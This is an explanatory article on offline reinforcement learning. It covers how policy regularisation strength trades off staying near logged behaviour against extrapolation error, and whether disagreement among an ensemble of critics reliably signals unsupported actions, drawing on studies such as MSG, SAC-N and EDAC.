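# Using disagreement among learned value estimates to set policy regularisation strength in offline reinforcement learning

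## What is offline reinforcement learning, and why regularise the policy?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains a system to make sequences of decisions using a numerical reward, usually by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, the system must learn a policy from a fixed dataset of past interactions, perhaps logged by an older controller or by human operators, with no further access to the environment. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) lists healthcare, education and robotics among its possible uses. In such fields, large records often exist already, while experiments are expensive or dangerous.

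Any offline reinforcement learning algorithm must determine how far its policy may depart from the behaviour in the dataset. A policy that stays very close repeats the mistakes of whoever produced the data, but one that departs freely relies on predictions about actions that nobody tried. Many algorithms control this departure with a single number, the regularisation strength. One line of research sets that number from the disagreement among several value estimates trained on the same data.

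### States, values and the Bellman target

At each time step, the environment is in a state s, such as the joint angles and velocities of a walking robot. The policy π chooses an action a, such as a set of motor torques. The environment then returns a numerical reward r and moves to a next state s′. The dataset is a large collection of such records (s, a, r, s′). A good policy achieves a high discounted sum of rewards, in which a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. The discount γ is slightly below 1, commonly 0.99.

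The behaviour policy, written β here, is whatever produced the data. Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019) define it in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* as the distribution of actions given states in the dataset, so the term applies even when several controllers or people contributed records.

The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following π from then on. A neural network called the critic learns to approximate it. The dataset seldom contains long stretches in which someone followed π, so the critic cannot simply average observed returns. It trains instead towards the Bellman target,

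y = r + γ Q(s′, π(s′)),

which adds the reward in the record to the critic's own discounted estimate of what follows. Training reduces the squared difference between Q(s, a) and y over the dataset. A second network, the actor, represents the policy, and its training adjusts it so that Q(s, π(s)) rises. The two updates alternate.

### How the critic's errors grow

The critic's loss includes only pairs (s, a) from the dataset. But the target uses Q(s′, π(s′)), and the dataset may contain no action similar to π(s′) in states like s′. No recorded reward constrains the critic's estimate for such an unsupported action, so the network extrapolates, overestimating some values and underestimating others.

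The critic's errors on unsupported actions do more harm than they would if the actor picked actions at random, because training moves the actor towards the highest prediction. Among unsupported actions, the highest prediction is disproportionately likely to be an overestimate. This overestimate then enters the target alongside the observed reward, and fitting the critic to that target inflates its value for (s, a), even though that pair is in the data. In later updates, the error spreads to the states that lead to s, and then to the states before those. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) called this extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*.

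A small calculation gives the scale. Suppose a state offers ten unsupported actions, each with a true value of 0, and the critic's estimate of each carries independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. Every single estimate is right on average. The largest of the ten is not: its expected value is about 1.54. An actor that picks the top-scoring action therefore puts 1.54 into the target where the truth is 0. If the same thing happens at the next state, and at every state after that, the total bias B satisfies

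B = 1.54 + 0.99 B, so B = 1.54 / 0.01 = 154.

The bias builds up to about 98 after a hundred rounds of backup. For comparison, no true value can exceed 100 in a task whose reward never exceeds 1 per step.

The example illustrates a mechanism, and the expected maximum in practice could be lower or higher. A real network's errors at neighbouring actions are correlated, which lowers the expected maximum. But a continuous action space offers far more than ten candidates, and with a hundred independent ones the expected maximum rises to about 2.5.

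Fujimoto and colleagues showed the effect in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm. They trained it offline on three datasets of a million time steps each:

- everything that another DDPG agent had experienced during training with heavy exploration noise;
- the growing record of a DDPG agent that was learning at the same time, so that both agents trained on identical data and only one of them acted;
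- the behaviour of an agent that had already become an expert.

In all three cases the offline agent performed much worse than the agent that supplied the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The second dataset gives the cleanest comparison because both agents used the same algorithm and data, yet the gap appeared in every trial. The third is perhaps the most instructive because expert data are the highest in quality but the narrowest in coverage. The offline agent trained on them quickly drifted to actions the expert never took, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn.

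An agent that can interact with the environment can correct such errors. If the critic overrates an action, the agent tries it, receives a lower reward than predicted, and the next update lowers the estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that overestimation can even be useful in this setting, because optimism about unfamiliar actions drives exploration. An offline agent collects no new data, so the error stays. They concluded that the policy should visit states and actions similar to those in the data, and proved that, for finite, deterministic problems, a suitably restricted form of Q-learning matches or beats the behaviour policy from any state in the dataset.

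### Two penalties for leaving the data

Policy regularisation turns that conclusion into a term in the actor's objective. One starts from a constrained problem, which is to maximise the estimated value while the distance between π and β stays below some limit. Replacing the limit with a price per unit of distance gives a penalty, and the price is α. (A related family of methods lowers the value estimates themselves and leaves the actor's objective alone.)

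The simplest version is TD3+BC, from Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*. TD3 is an online actor-critic algorithm that trains two critics and uses the lower of their two predictions in the target. *SelfBC* (2024) writes this target as

y = r + γ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)),

where a′ is the actor's choice plus a little clipped noise. Taking the minimum trims some overestimation, but both critics can be too high at the same unsupported action. Fujimoto and Gu added a behavioural cloning term, standardised the state features, and changed nothing else. Their published objective for the actor is to maximise the average over the dataset of

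λ Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)².

Here a larger λ takes the policy further from the data. Dividing through by λ leaves the best policy unchanged and gives

Q(s, π(s)) − α (π(s) − a)², with α = 1/λ,

the form that *Improving TD3-BC* (2022) uses, in which a larger α means closer to the data. Conventions differ enough to cause trouble: *SelfBC* attaches the letter α to the Q term, so its α runs in the opposite direction.

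In this objective, α converts squared distance between actions into units of value. If every reward is multiplied by ten, α must also be multiplied by ten to have the same effect. TD3+BC deals with this by dividing Q by its mean absolute value over each training batch, as *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) describes. This correction is rough. In a task that never terminates, adding 1 to every reward adds 100 to every value at γ = 0.99. The differences in value between actions stay the same, but the divisor changes, which changes the effective strength of the regularisation.

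The second standard form suits policies that assign probabilities to actions. It measures distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average under π of log(π(a)/β(a)). For one state, with s left out of the notation, the problem is to maximise

Σ π(a) Q(a) − α Σ π(a) log(π(a)/β(a)), subject to Σ π(a) = 1.

Attach a Lagrange multiplier ν to the constraint and set the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero:

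Q(a) − α log(π(a)/β(a)) − α − ν = 0.

Solving for π(a) gives β(a) exp(Q(a)/α) times a factor exp(−1 − ν/α), which is the same for every action and only serves to make the probabilities sum to 1. Hence

π(a) = β(a) exp(Q(a)/α) / Z, where Z = Σ β(b) exp(Q(b)/α).

The KL divergence is convex in π, so the objective is concave and this stationary point is its maximum. *Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same solution, with 1/λ in place of α. The formula gives the best policy for a fixed critic, but the critic also changes during training because its target depends on π.

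If π and β are Gaussians with the same fixed standard deviation σ in every direction, their KL divergence equals the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ². The squared error penalty in TD3+BC is then equivalent to a KL penalty with a different coefficient.

A state with two actions illustrates the effect of α. The behaviour policy takes the usual action 99% of the time and the rare one 1% of the time, and the critic's value estimate is 5 units higher for the rare action.

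| α | Probability of the rare action under the regularised policy |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.6% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 11% |
| 5 | 2.7% |
| 20 | 1.3% |

If the 5 units are real, an α of 5 or more prevents nearly all of the available improvement, but if they are extrapolation error, an α of 0.5 commits the policy to a mistake.

As α approaches zero, the KL-regularised policy puts all its probability on the highest-rated action to which β gives nonzero probability. In theory this excludes actions absent from the data, but β is usually a fitted model, and a Gaussian model gives every action some probability, so no action is excluded. TD3+BC with α at zero is TD3 run offline, so the full problem of extrapolation error returns.

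At the other extreme, as α grows very large, the critic loses its influence on the policy. The KL form returns β itself, and TD3+BC returns the average recorded action in each state, so both reduce to behavioural cloning. The average can be a bad action. If half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their average runs into it. This is one reason recent algorithms represent behaviour with more flexible generative models. *DeFlow* (Mu and Zhang, 2026), for example, uses flow matching, which gradually transforms random noise into actions. Such a model describes the data better, but someone still has to choose how far the policy may move from the recorded behaviour.

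### The trouble with one fixed strength

Im, Kolobov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Policy Steering through One-Step Flow Policies*, measured how much the choice of α matters by varying it from 0.01 to 300 on three tasks from OGBench, a benchmark of simulated robot problems. For QC-MFQL, which penalises squared distance from a generative model of the behaviour, the success rate peaked sharply at a task-specific α. They attribute the variation in the best α to reward scale, dataset diversity and model capacity. In a two-dimensional toy problem with the reward in one corner, policies with a large α stayed where the data were and missed the reward, while policies with a small α produced actions outside the data.

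Their own method, which has no α of this kind, stayed stable over the same range. To include it in the sweep, they multiplied the loss that trains its generative model by α, and this loss does not compete with value maximisation inside any one network. The sweep is good evidence that an explicit penalty is sensitive to α, but weaker evidence that their method is robust.

In simulation, one can find the best value by trying many. On a physical robot, as Im and colleagues stress, each attempt takes time and risks damage. Fujimoto and Gu had raised a more basic objection in 2021, that choosing settings by running the resulting policies in the environment contradicts the premise of offline learning that they can't be run there.

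More careful tuning might cure sensitivity alone, but the right strength also varies within a single problem, including over the course of training. Early on, the actor chooses poor actions, and a strong pull towards the data helps. Once the actor produces realistic actions, the same pull mostly drags it back towards the dataset's mistakes. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the best policy cannot be a resting point of the regularised objective for any α above zero, unless the data already recommend the best action. At that action, the slope of the value function is zero, but the slope of the imitation penalty is not. More precisely, a squared-error penalty pulls towards the mean recorded action, so the problem arises when that mean differs from the best action.

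The paper illustrates this with a one-step task. An action is a point in the plane, its value is minus its squared distance from (0, 0), and the 10,000 recorded actions scatter around (2, 2). With the exact value function and a squared-error penalty, setting the derivative to zero gives a regularised optimum of 2α/(1 + α) in each coordinate. An α of 0.1 gives about (0.18, 0.18) and an α of 10 about (1.82, 1.82). In the experiment, policies trained with three kinds of imitation term all settled between (0, 0) and (2, 2). Because the task supplies the true values, the smallest α necessarily performs best. The task therefore shows how much value is lost by imitating the recorded actions, but not how imitation guards against errors in learned value estimates.

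The proposed remedy changes the action that the actor imitates, without changing α. During the second half of training, it replaces a recorded action with one from a slowly updated copy of the actor if that action lies closer to the direction in which the critic's estimate rises. It gives a replacement less weight when its estimated value is unusual for that state. With this change, TD3+BC's average score on nine D4RL datasets of simulated locomotion rose from 75.3 to 87.7, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

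Two of the nine datasets supply about three quarters of that gain. The score rose from 59.3 to 101.8 on Hopper-medium, which records a partly trained policy, and from 60.9 to 101.4 on Hopper-medium-replay, which holds the experience gathered while training such a policy. On HalfCheetah-medium it rose only from 48.3 to 49.5. Imitating poor actions therefore lowers the score much more on some datasets than on others. Without the reduced weight on unusual values, the average fell to 74.3, slightly below plain TD3+BC, with the largest drops on datasets that include some expert behaviour. Loosening the constraint to stay close to the data helped only when something limited where it was loosened. That limit depended on a parameter that the experimenters set by hand according to the breadth of the data, using 0.3 for the narrow medium-expert sets, 0.5 for medium and 1 for medium-replay.

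None of this proves that an adaptive strength beats a constant one, and an older result suggests the opposite. In 2019 Wu and colleagues found that regularisation strength significantly affected performance, and they searched over five settings for every algorithm and environment. They also tested the BEAR algorithm, which raises α whenever the policy's distance from the data exceeds a chosen threshold. The policy almost always exceeded the recommended threshold, so α kept rising. A fixed α did modestly but consistently better, even after they tuned both versions. An adaptive rule can therefore do worse than a good constant if it responds to the wrong quantity. However, their constant had the advantage of being chosen by running the trained policies in the simulator. Later methods such as ReBRAC also get strong results from fixed strengths tuned in advance.

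BEAR's rule responds to distance from the data but not to the amount of evidence behind a value estimate, which also matters when choosing α. The rare action in the table makes up 1% of the behaviour. In a region of states with 100,000 records, that is 1,000 examples, and the 5-unit advantage is probably real, whereas in a region with 100 records it is a single example, and the advantage may well be noise. The KL formula contains only β(a), Q(a) and α, so it gives the same result in both cases. Raising α to guard against noise in the second case discards the improvement in the first. Telling the cases apart requires a measure of how precisely the data determine each estimate. One candidate is the spread of estimates across an ensemble of critics trained on the same dataset.

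## What does disagreement among value estimates measure?

Disagreement among the critics in an ensemble depends on what the designer varies between them. If training were a deterministic function of the data, the critics would be identical and would never disagree. Some choices produce disagreement that shrinks as data is added, while others produce disagreement that only shows whether an action has any data.

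### Why networks trained on the same data differ

Ensemble members usually differ because they start with different initial weights. Each network begins as a different random function, and training changes it only as far as fitting the data requires. Where data are plentiful, all members fit the same targets and end up with similar estimates. Elsewhere, they keep part of their starting function. *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi, 2020) tested Ensemble-DQN, a Q-learning method for Atari games in which all members train on identical batches in the same order and differ only in their initial weights.

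Bootstrap sampling also varies the data by training each member on its own resample, drawn with replacement and equal in size to the original dataset. On average, about 37% of resamples leave out any given record, so an action that appears only once in the dataset is missing from some members' training data.

A randomised prior gives each member a second network with fixed random weights, and the member's prediction is the sum of the two networks' outputs. Training teaches the first network to cancel the fixed one on the data but does not require it to do so elsewhere, so the members' predictions still differ where there are no records.

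Disagreement among critics also has a source that ordinary regression lacks, because critics' training targets contain predictions. If each ensemble member computes its target for state s from its own estimate of the value of the next state, s′, then disagreement about s′ leads to disagreement about s.

### Uncertain values and random returns

Suppose an action gives a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability and the episode then ends. Its value is 5, and the standard deviation of the return is also 5. This randomness is called aleatoric uncertainty, and collecting more data does not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the average return. After 10,000 records of the action, the estimated average has a standard error of only 0.05.

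A critic trained on squared error predicts the average, so an ensemble of such critics should agree closely about this action despite its random payoff. Agarwal and colleagues compared Ensemble-DQN with the distributional algorithm QR-DQN, using the same network with 200 outputs per action for both. Each Ensemble-DQN output estimates the action's value, while each QR-DQN output estimates one quantile of its return. For this action, QR-DQN's outputs would lie near 0 and near 10 however large the dataset grew. Using their spread to set α would therefore tighten the constraint even when there was enough data to estimate the payoffs accurately.

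Randomness in returns still affects epistemic uncertainty indirectly, because a noisier return takes more records to average out.

### The linear case

A linear model makes this dependence exact. Let φ be the feature vector of a state and action, and suppose the value is φᵀw for some unknown weights w. Stack the feature vectors of the recorded pairs as the rows of a matrix Φ. The targets are y = Φw + ε, where the noise terms in ε are independent with variance σ². Provided that ΦᵀΦ is invertible, least squares gives

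ŵ = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀy, so ŵ − w = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀε.

The covariance of ŵ is (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀ(σ²I)Φ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹, which simplifies to σ²(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹. The variance of the prediction φᵀŵ is then

σ² φᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ.

If every state-action pair has its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others, ΦᵀΦ is a diagonal matrix of counts. The variance for a pair with n records is σ²/n and the standard deviation is σ/√n, so an action seen 100 times has a tenth of the standard deviation of an action seen once.

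The KL formula did not include this quantity. In the earlier example, a rare action had an estimated advantage of 5 units, based on either 1,000 records or one. If σ is 10, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.3 with 1,000 records and 10 with one.

Continuous actions almost never repeat exactly, so counts have no direct meaning there, but the general formula still applies. Take a single state, a one-dimensional action a, and the features (1, a). The variance becomes

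σ² [1/n + (a − ā)² / Σ(aᵢ − ā)²],

where ā is the mean recorded action. With 100 recorded actions that have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, the uncertainty is 0.1σ at a = 0 and about σ at a = 1. An action far from the data is as uncertain as one with a single record.

The formula describes how ŵ would vary if someone collected the dataset again. Bootstrap resampling approximates that variation, but it fails when an action has very few records. If an action has only one record, every resample that contains the record gives the action the same value, so these resamples cannot be used to estimate σ.

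When ensemble members differ in their initial weights, their disagreement measures a different quantity. Gradient descent changes the weights only along combinations of the recorded feature vectors. Let φ⊥ be the part of φ that no such combination can reproduce. Training never alters the contribution of φ⊥, so if the initial weights are independent with standard deviation τ, the members' final predictions have a spread of τ‖φ⊥‖. With one feature per pair, this spread is τ for an action with no records and zero for any other, so it is the same for an action with one record as for an action with 100. Stopping training early makes the spread depend partly on the number of records, because predictions for frequently recorded pairs move away from their initial values faster.

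### What changes in deep networks

Deep networks learn their own features, and the spread of an ensemble of them mixes the effects of the data sample and the random seed. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) separates the two effects on four classification tasks by training a separate ensemble on each of several bootstrapped versions of each dataset. The part of the uncertainty due to the seed was larger on all four tasks. The part due to resampling the data ranged from 0.21 times its size on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs, to 0.55 times on a set of 900 skin images.

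So most of the disagreement in an ordinary deep ensemble would not come from redrawing the data. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) calls the part due to the random seed procedural variability, and argues that averaging enough separately trained networks removes it from the prediction without new data. That fits poorly with defining epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that more data would reduce. Disagreement across seeds may still be a useful guide, since the seed matters most where the data constrain the network least. Jain and Bates prove that their bootstrap measure converges to a Bayesian measure of epistemic uncertainty, which falls as 1/n, but the proof assumes a correctly specified model with identifiable parameters, and they concede that both assumptions look tenuous for deep networks.

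Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, are more sceptical. They studied networks with more features than data points, in which the hidden layer is random and fixed and only the output layer is trained. The average of infinitely many such networks equals a single infinitely wide one. The variance within the ensemble is therefore the expected squared difference between a finite network and the infinitely wide one, so it measures how much predictions would change with extra capacity.

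If the features follow a Gaussian distribution, this variance is also proportional to the posterior variance of a Gaussian process, a standard measure of how poorly the data determine a prediction. Even then, its scale depends on the network, because the variance is inversely proportional to D − N − 1, where D is the number of features and N the number of data points. With six data points, going from 200 to 400 features roughly halves the variance, although the data stay the same. With ReLU features, which are closer to those in real networks, the two variances were not proportional and differed substantially across the input range.

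An error in the overall scale of the disagreement does little harm when choosing α, because a tunable multiplier can correct it. An error in how the disagreement ranks actions is worse, because some unsupported actions would then appear safer than supported ones. The theory does not establish how often this happens in trained critics, whose hidden layers also learn.

Bootstrapped targets can also violate the linear derivation's assumption that the noise in each record is independent. If 100 records of an action all lead to the same poorly known next state, their targets contain the same error in Q(s′, π(s′)), and averaging them does not reduce it. The value of an action can therefore be very uncertain even when the data contain many records of it.

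The spread among members also does not measure any error that they all share. In the example with features (1, a), suppose the robot falls whenever a exceeds 0.5. Every member would extend the same straight line past that point, and the formula would give the same uncertainty as if the line were correct.

### Own targets and shared targets

How the members compute their targets determines whether the error at s′ appears in the spread at s. With independent targets, member i trains towards r + γQᵢ(s′, π(s′)). With a shared target, all members train towards the same number, often computed from the minimum of their predictions or from the mean minus a multiple of their standard deviation.

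Suppose fitting adds disagreement with standard deviation u at every step of an endless path. Under a shared target, the spread stays at u because differences at later steps don't pass back to earlier ones. Under independent targets, the disagreements accumulate. If they are independent across steps, their variances sum to u²/(1 − γ²), so the spread is about 7u at γ = 0.99. If each member instead repeats its own error at every step, the spread is 100u.

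Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (*Why So Pessimistic?*, 2022) illustrated the difference in a simulated corridor. States run from −1 to 1, the action shifts the state, and only the far right end gives a reward. They deleted all records that touched the middle third, then evaluated a policy that always moves right by 0.1. The policy's value should be nearly certain to the right of the gap but uncertain to the left, even where records are plentiful, because from there the policy has to cross the gap. An ensemble of 64 networks with independent targets reproduced this pattern.

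The spread among critics trained on independent targets estimates uncertainty about the whole future return. With a shared target, the spread is a more local measure, closer to whether the data cover this action in this state. A rule that sets α from the spread among independently trained critics may therefore tighten the constraint at an action the data cover well, because of a gap in the data many steps later.

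### How a pessimistic target can become optimistic

Methods often take an ensemble's mean minus its standard deviation as a lower confidence bound and use this bound in a target that all members share. Ghasemipour and colleagues prove that the resulting value estimate can be higher than the one the same ensemble would give without any pessimism.

Their theorem concerns infinitely wide networks that evaluate a fixed policy and fit their targets fully in each round. Two quantities determine the answer. The matrix C records how much the prediction for each next pair (s′, π(s′)) rises when the target of each record rises by one unit. The vector d holds one member's leftover differences from initialisation at those next pairs, the counterpart of φ⊥ᵀw₀ in the linear case, where w₀ is the member's initial weight vector. After many rounds, the amounts subtracted from the ordinary estimate are

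- with independent targets, sd[(I + γC + γ²C² + …) d];
- with a shared target, (I + γC + γ²C² + …) sd[d].

Here sd is the standard deviation over members for each pair. The sums converge if γ‖C‖ is below 1. A standard deviation is never negative, so independent targets never turn the penalty into a bonus. The shared version multiplies positive numbers by a matrix that may have negative entries, so its penalty can become a bonus.

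Ordinary extrapolation can produce negative entries. A straight line through two points, y₀ at x = 0 and y₁ at x = 1, predicts 2y₁ − y₀ at x = 2, so lowering y₀ raises the prediction. Pessimism that lowers the target at x = 0 therefore makes the estimate at x = 2 more optimistic.

Suppose two records have next pairs A and B, and initialisation produces a spread of 1 at A and an independent spread of 3 at B. The second record's target contains the value of B, and the prediction at A falls by 0.9 for each unit added to that target. The other entries of C are zero. With γ = 0.99, shared pessimism lowers the second target by 0.99 × 3 = 2.97, which raises the prediction at A by 2.67. Subtracting A's own spread of 1 leaves the supposed lower bound 1.67 above the ordinary estimate. With independent targets, the spreads of 1 and 2.67 combine to √(1² + 2.67²) = 2.85, and the bound lies 2.85 below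 the ordinary estimate.

To check that the problem was easy to produce, Ghasemipour and colleagues ran a simulation with linear critics. Each state and action was a random vector of 30 numbers, each dataset held five episodes of five steps, and γ was 0.5. They generated 1,000 such problems and discarded those in which value learning could diverge. In 221 of the remaining runs, the shared penalty became a bonus for at least one next pair. This shows that the reversal needs no elaborate construction, but it gives little idea of how often the reversal happens in practice, since one pair out of 25 was enough for a run to count and the next states had no relation to the actions.

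### Independent critics in MSG

Their remedy is an algorithm called Model Standard-deviation Gradients (MSG). Each critic trains towards its own target with no pessimism in it. Only the actor uses the ensemble as a whole, maximising

mean of Qᵢ(s, π(s)) − k × standard deviation of Qᵢ(s, π(s)),

with k set to 4 or 8 in the main experiments. MSG can also add a term to the critics' loss that lowers their values at the policy's actions relative to the recorded ones.

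The largest gains came on the antmaze tasks, in which a simulated four-legged robot must combine pieces of recorded paths to cross a maze and is rewarded only at the goal. On the two datasets for the largest maze, MSG with 64 critics scored 72.6 and 71.4, compared with 39.6 and 47.5 for implicit Q-learning, a strong earlier method that avoids evaluating unrecorded actions. Versions of MSG with shared targets failed on the medium and large mazes, although the code differed by only two lines.

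Either excessive caution or accidental optimism could have made the shared versions fail. When the entries of C are positive, a shared target is more pessimistic than independent ones, because it sums standard deviations that would otherwise partly cancel. On the endless path described above, with k = 4 and independent disagreements, the shared penalty is 400u and the independent one about 28u. Whichever caused the failure, the same k has a very different effect under the two kinds of target.

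Disagreement alone may not be enough on narrow datasets, such as those with only expert behaviour. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that MSG could need the extra term on the critics in these cases. They argue that an ensemble cannot predict the consequences of poor actions if the data contain none. On the simulated locomotion tasks, going from four critics to 64 made no noticeable difference.

### Two critics, many critics and cheaper substitutes

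Many actor-critic algorithms, including TD3+BC, already train two critics, so computing the absolute difference between their estimates takes almost no extra computation. But this difference is a noisy measure of the underlying spread. If the two estimates have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1, they fall within 0.1 of each other about 6% of the time by chance. The difference has a relative error of about 76%, compared with roughly 24% for the standard deviation of ten critics and 9% for that of 64. Averaging over a batch of states reduces the noise if one α serves the whole batch, but by less than it would if the errors were independent across states, because a network's errors at similar states are correlated.

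Because TD3's critics share a target, their difference is mainly the local kind of spread. That target uses the minimum of their estimates, which is a rough lower confidence bound. With Gaussian errors, the expected minimum lies 0.56 standard deviations below the mean for two critics, 1.54 for ten and about 2.35 for 64. Adding critics and taking their minimum, as SAC-N does, therefore makes the target more pessimistic as well as making the measured spread more precise.

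Larger ensembles require more computation. Several designs reduce it by sharing weights between members, and Ghasemipour and colleagues timed these designs in MSG. The table shows training speed relative to a single critic.

| Design | 4 members | 64 members |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Batch Ensembles: shared weights, rescaled for each member | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| One network with several inputs and outputs | 0.90 | 0.61 |
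| Shared layers with separate output heads | 0.92 | 0.88 |

Putting separate output heads on shared layers is the fastest design, but its spread is the least informative. The heads are linear models with the same features φ, so the linear analysis applies to them directly. If the shared layers give an unsupported action features that the data already cover, the heads will agree about its value however wrong they are. With a few hundred features and a million records, least squares usually has a single solution, so heads trained to convergence on the same targets would agree about every action. Any remaining spread would come from unfinished training. Random Ensemble Mixture, the main method of Agarwal and colleagues, trains random weighted averages of its heads, and they prove that under mild assumptions the heads become identical at the optimum. This doesn't harm the method, which uses the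 ensemble to stabilise learning, but it means that disagreement among the heads can't measure uncertainty there.

Rank-one designs vary every layer. In Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning*, member k has the weight matrix

W_k = W ∘ (v_k s_kᵀ),

where ∘ multiplies matching entries, all members share W, and each member has its own vectors v_k and s_k. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, ten separate networks need 655,360 weights, whereas the rank-one design needs 70,656. Random signs in the vectors make the members differ at the start.

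On one Hopper dataset, the rank-one method took 17.8 seconds per epoch, compared with 103 for PBRL, an earlier algorithm with separate critics. PBRL also samples unsupported actions and computes randomised priors, so sharing weights accounts for only part of the speedup. The rank-one method averaged a score of 83.6 across 15 locomotion datasets, compared with 74.4 for PBRL.

These scores do not establish that the spread of an efficient ensemble measures the same thing as the spread of separate networks. Nguyen and colleagues checked the spread directly only in a one-dimensional regression, where the outputs spread apart outside the range of the training data. Their critics share a minimum target, and the results depended heavily on the number of members. On one dataset for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, the score was 0.19 with two members, 112.8 with ten and 0.4 with 20. The average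 value estimate was 3 × 10¹¹ with two members and −2 × 10¹² with 20, both far outside any plausible return. Their tests also covered only locomotion, where efficient ensembles had already done well. In MSG, Batch Ensembles, which use the same rank-one construction, were competitive on locomotion but failed for most settings on antmaze, where separate critics succeeded.

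## How well does disagreement reveal unsupported actions?

A direct way to test whether agreement among critics identifies supported actions is to train a policy only to seek agreement. Fujimoto and colleagues did this on Hopper with a million time steps of expert data. They trained ensembles of four and ten critics, gave each critic separate batches, and trained the actor to minimise the standard deviation of the critics' predictions. If the standard deviation measured uncertainty perfectly, the actor would pick the most certain action in every state, which on expert data means copying the expert.

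Neither the ensemble of four critics nor the ensemble of ten kept the policy to the expert's actions. Both policies performed worse than BCQ, the paper's algorithm, which chooses among actions sampled from a generative model of the data. Fujimoto and colleagues judged the uncertainty estimate from ten critics more accurate than the one from four, and thought a much larger ensemble might succeed but would need a lot of computation.

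The value estimates did stay stable, which they took as evidence that ensembles remove large extrapolation errors. Another explanation is that this actor never maximised value. It was therefore not drawn towards overestimated actions, so the feedback that made DDPG's estimates diverge on expert data was missing.

The test is severe because the actor searches for low spread and will find any action where the spread is low by chance. Suppose the true standard deviation is 1 at every unsupported action. Four critics with independent Gaussian errors will have a sample standard deviation below 0.3 at about 3.4% of those actions, and ten critics at about 0.02%. Chance agreement could therefore mislead an actor with four critics, but it is a poor explanation for the failure with ten, and it is more likely that the critics' errors were not independent.

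### Recorded actions and random ones

An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, got a more encouraging result from an easier comparison. They trained SAC-N with ten critics on HalfCheetah-medium and, at states from the dataset, compared the spread at actions from the behaviour policy with the spread at actions drawn uniformly from the action space. Averaged over four seeds, the spread was higher for the random actions throughout training. The critics shared a target, so this was the local kind of spread, which should be better at detecting unsupported actions.

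They also measured how far the lowest prediction lay below the mean, which is the penalty SAC-N applies. The difference in penalty between random and recorded actions grew as they added critics, but larger ensembles don't necessarily separate the two groups better. The expected minimum falls further below the mean with every added critic, so the difference would grow even if the spreads stayed the same.

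Random actions are also the easiest unsupported actions to detect, since most are far from the data. A trained actor is more likely to propose actions just outside the data, in directions where the critics predict an improvement. An and colleagues found signs that the spread is too low for these actions. On Hopper-medium, SAC-N needed as many as 500 critics to learn stably, and it scored lower when the critics' gradients with respect to the action were more alike.

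To see why similar gradients matter, suppose that all critics agree at a recorded action a and are roughly linear nearby. Let gᵢ be the gradient of critic i at a. A step of length k in the direction w changes that critic's prediction by k wᵀgᵢ, so the variance across critics after the step is

k² wᵀ Var(g) w.

An and colleagues scale every gradient to length 1 and assume that the least similar pair of gradients has a cosine similarity of 1 − ε. They prove that the variance in some direction is then at most k²ε(N − 1)/(Nd), where N is the number of critics and d is the number of action dimensions. When ε is small, the ensemble barely penalises unsupported actions in that direction.

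The actor may well move in the direction in which the critics disagree least. Suppose two critics have gradients of length 1 that point 10° to either side of a direction m. A step of 0.5 along m raises both predictions by 0.49, which creates no disagreement. A step of 0.5 at right angles to m raises one prediction by 0.087 and lowers the other by the same amount. Disagreement is therefore lowest in the direction in which the average estimate rises fastest. The gradients of real critics also differ in length, which causes some disagreement along m.

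An and colleagues' remedy, EDAC, adds a term to the critics' loss that pushes their gradients apart at recorded actions. EDAC averaged 85.2 over 18 locomotion datasets, compared with 84.5 for SAC-N. On the Hopper datasets, it needed fewer than 50 critics, while SAC-N needed 200 to 500. This suggests that ordinary training leaves too little disagreement just outside the data. However, part of EDAC's disagreement comes from the added term, so its size is a less direct guide to how much evidence the data contain.

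### Correlations over six points

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report much stronger results in *Posterior-Averaged Bellman Flow Matching for Distributional Critics*. Their two critics each predict a distribution of returns. On one OGBench puzzle task, the critics' disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.943 with the absolute error of their predictions, and a second signal, called unsupported mass, had a correlation of 0.886.

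Li and colleagues took 128 held-out state-action pairs and mixed each action with a random one in six proportions, from 0% to 100% random in steps of 20 points. They found the true value of each mixed action by executing it in the simulator, following the trained policy from then on, and averaging 64 such runs. They repeated this for eight training seeds, averaged the disagreement, unsupported mass and error over all pairs and seeds at each mixing level, and correlated the averages.

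Each correlation therefore compares two lists of six numbers. For six ranks without ties, Spearman's coefficient is

1 − Σd²/35,

where d is the difference between a level's two ranks. A value of 0.943 is 1 − 2/35, which means that the two lists differ by one swap of neighbouring levels. A value of 0.886 is 1 − 4/35, or two such swaps. The difference between the two signals amounts to a single swap, which is no basis for preferring one of them.

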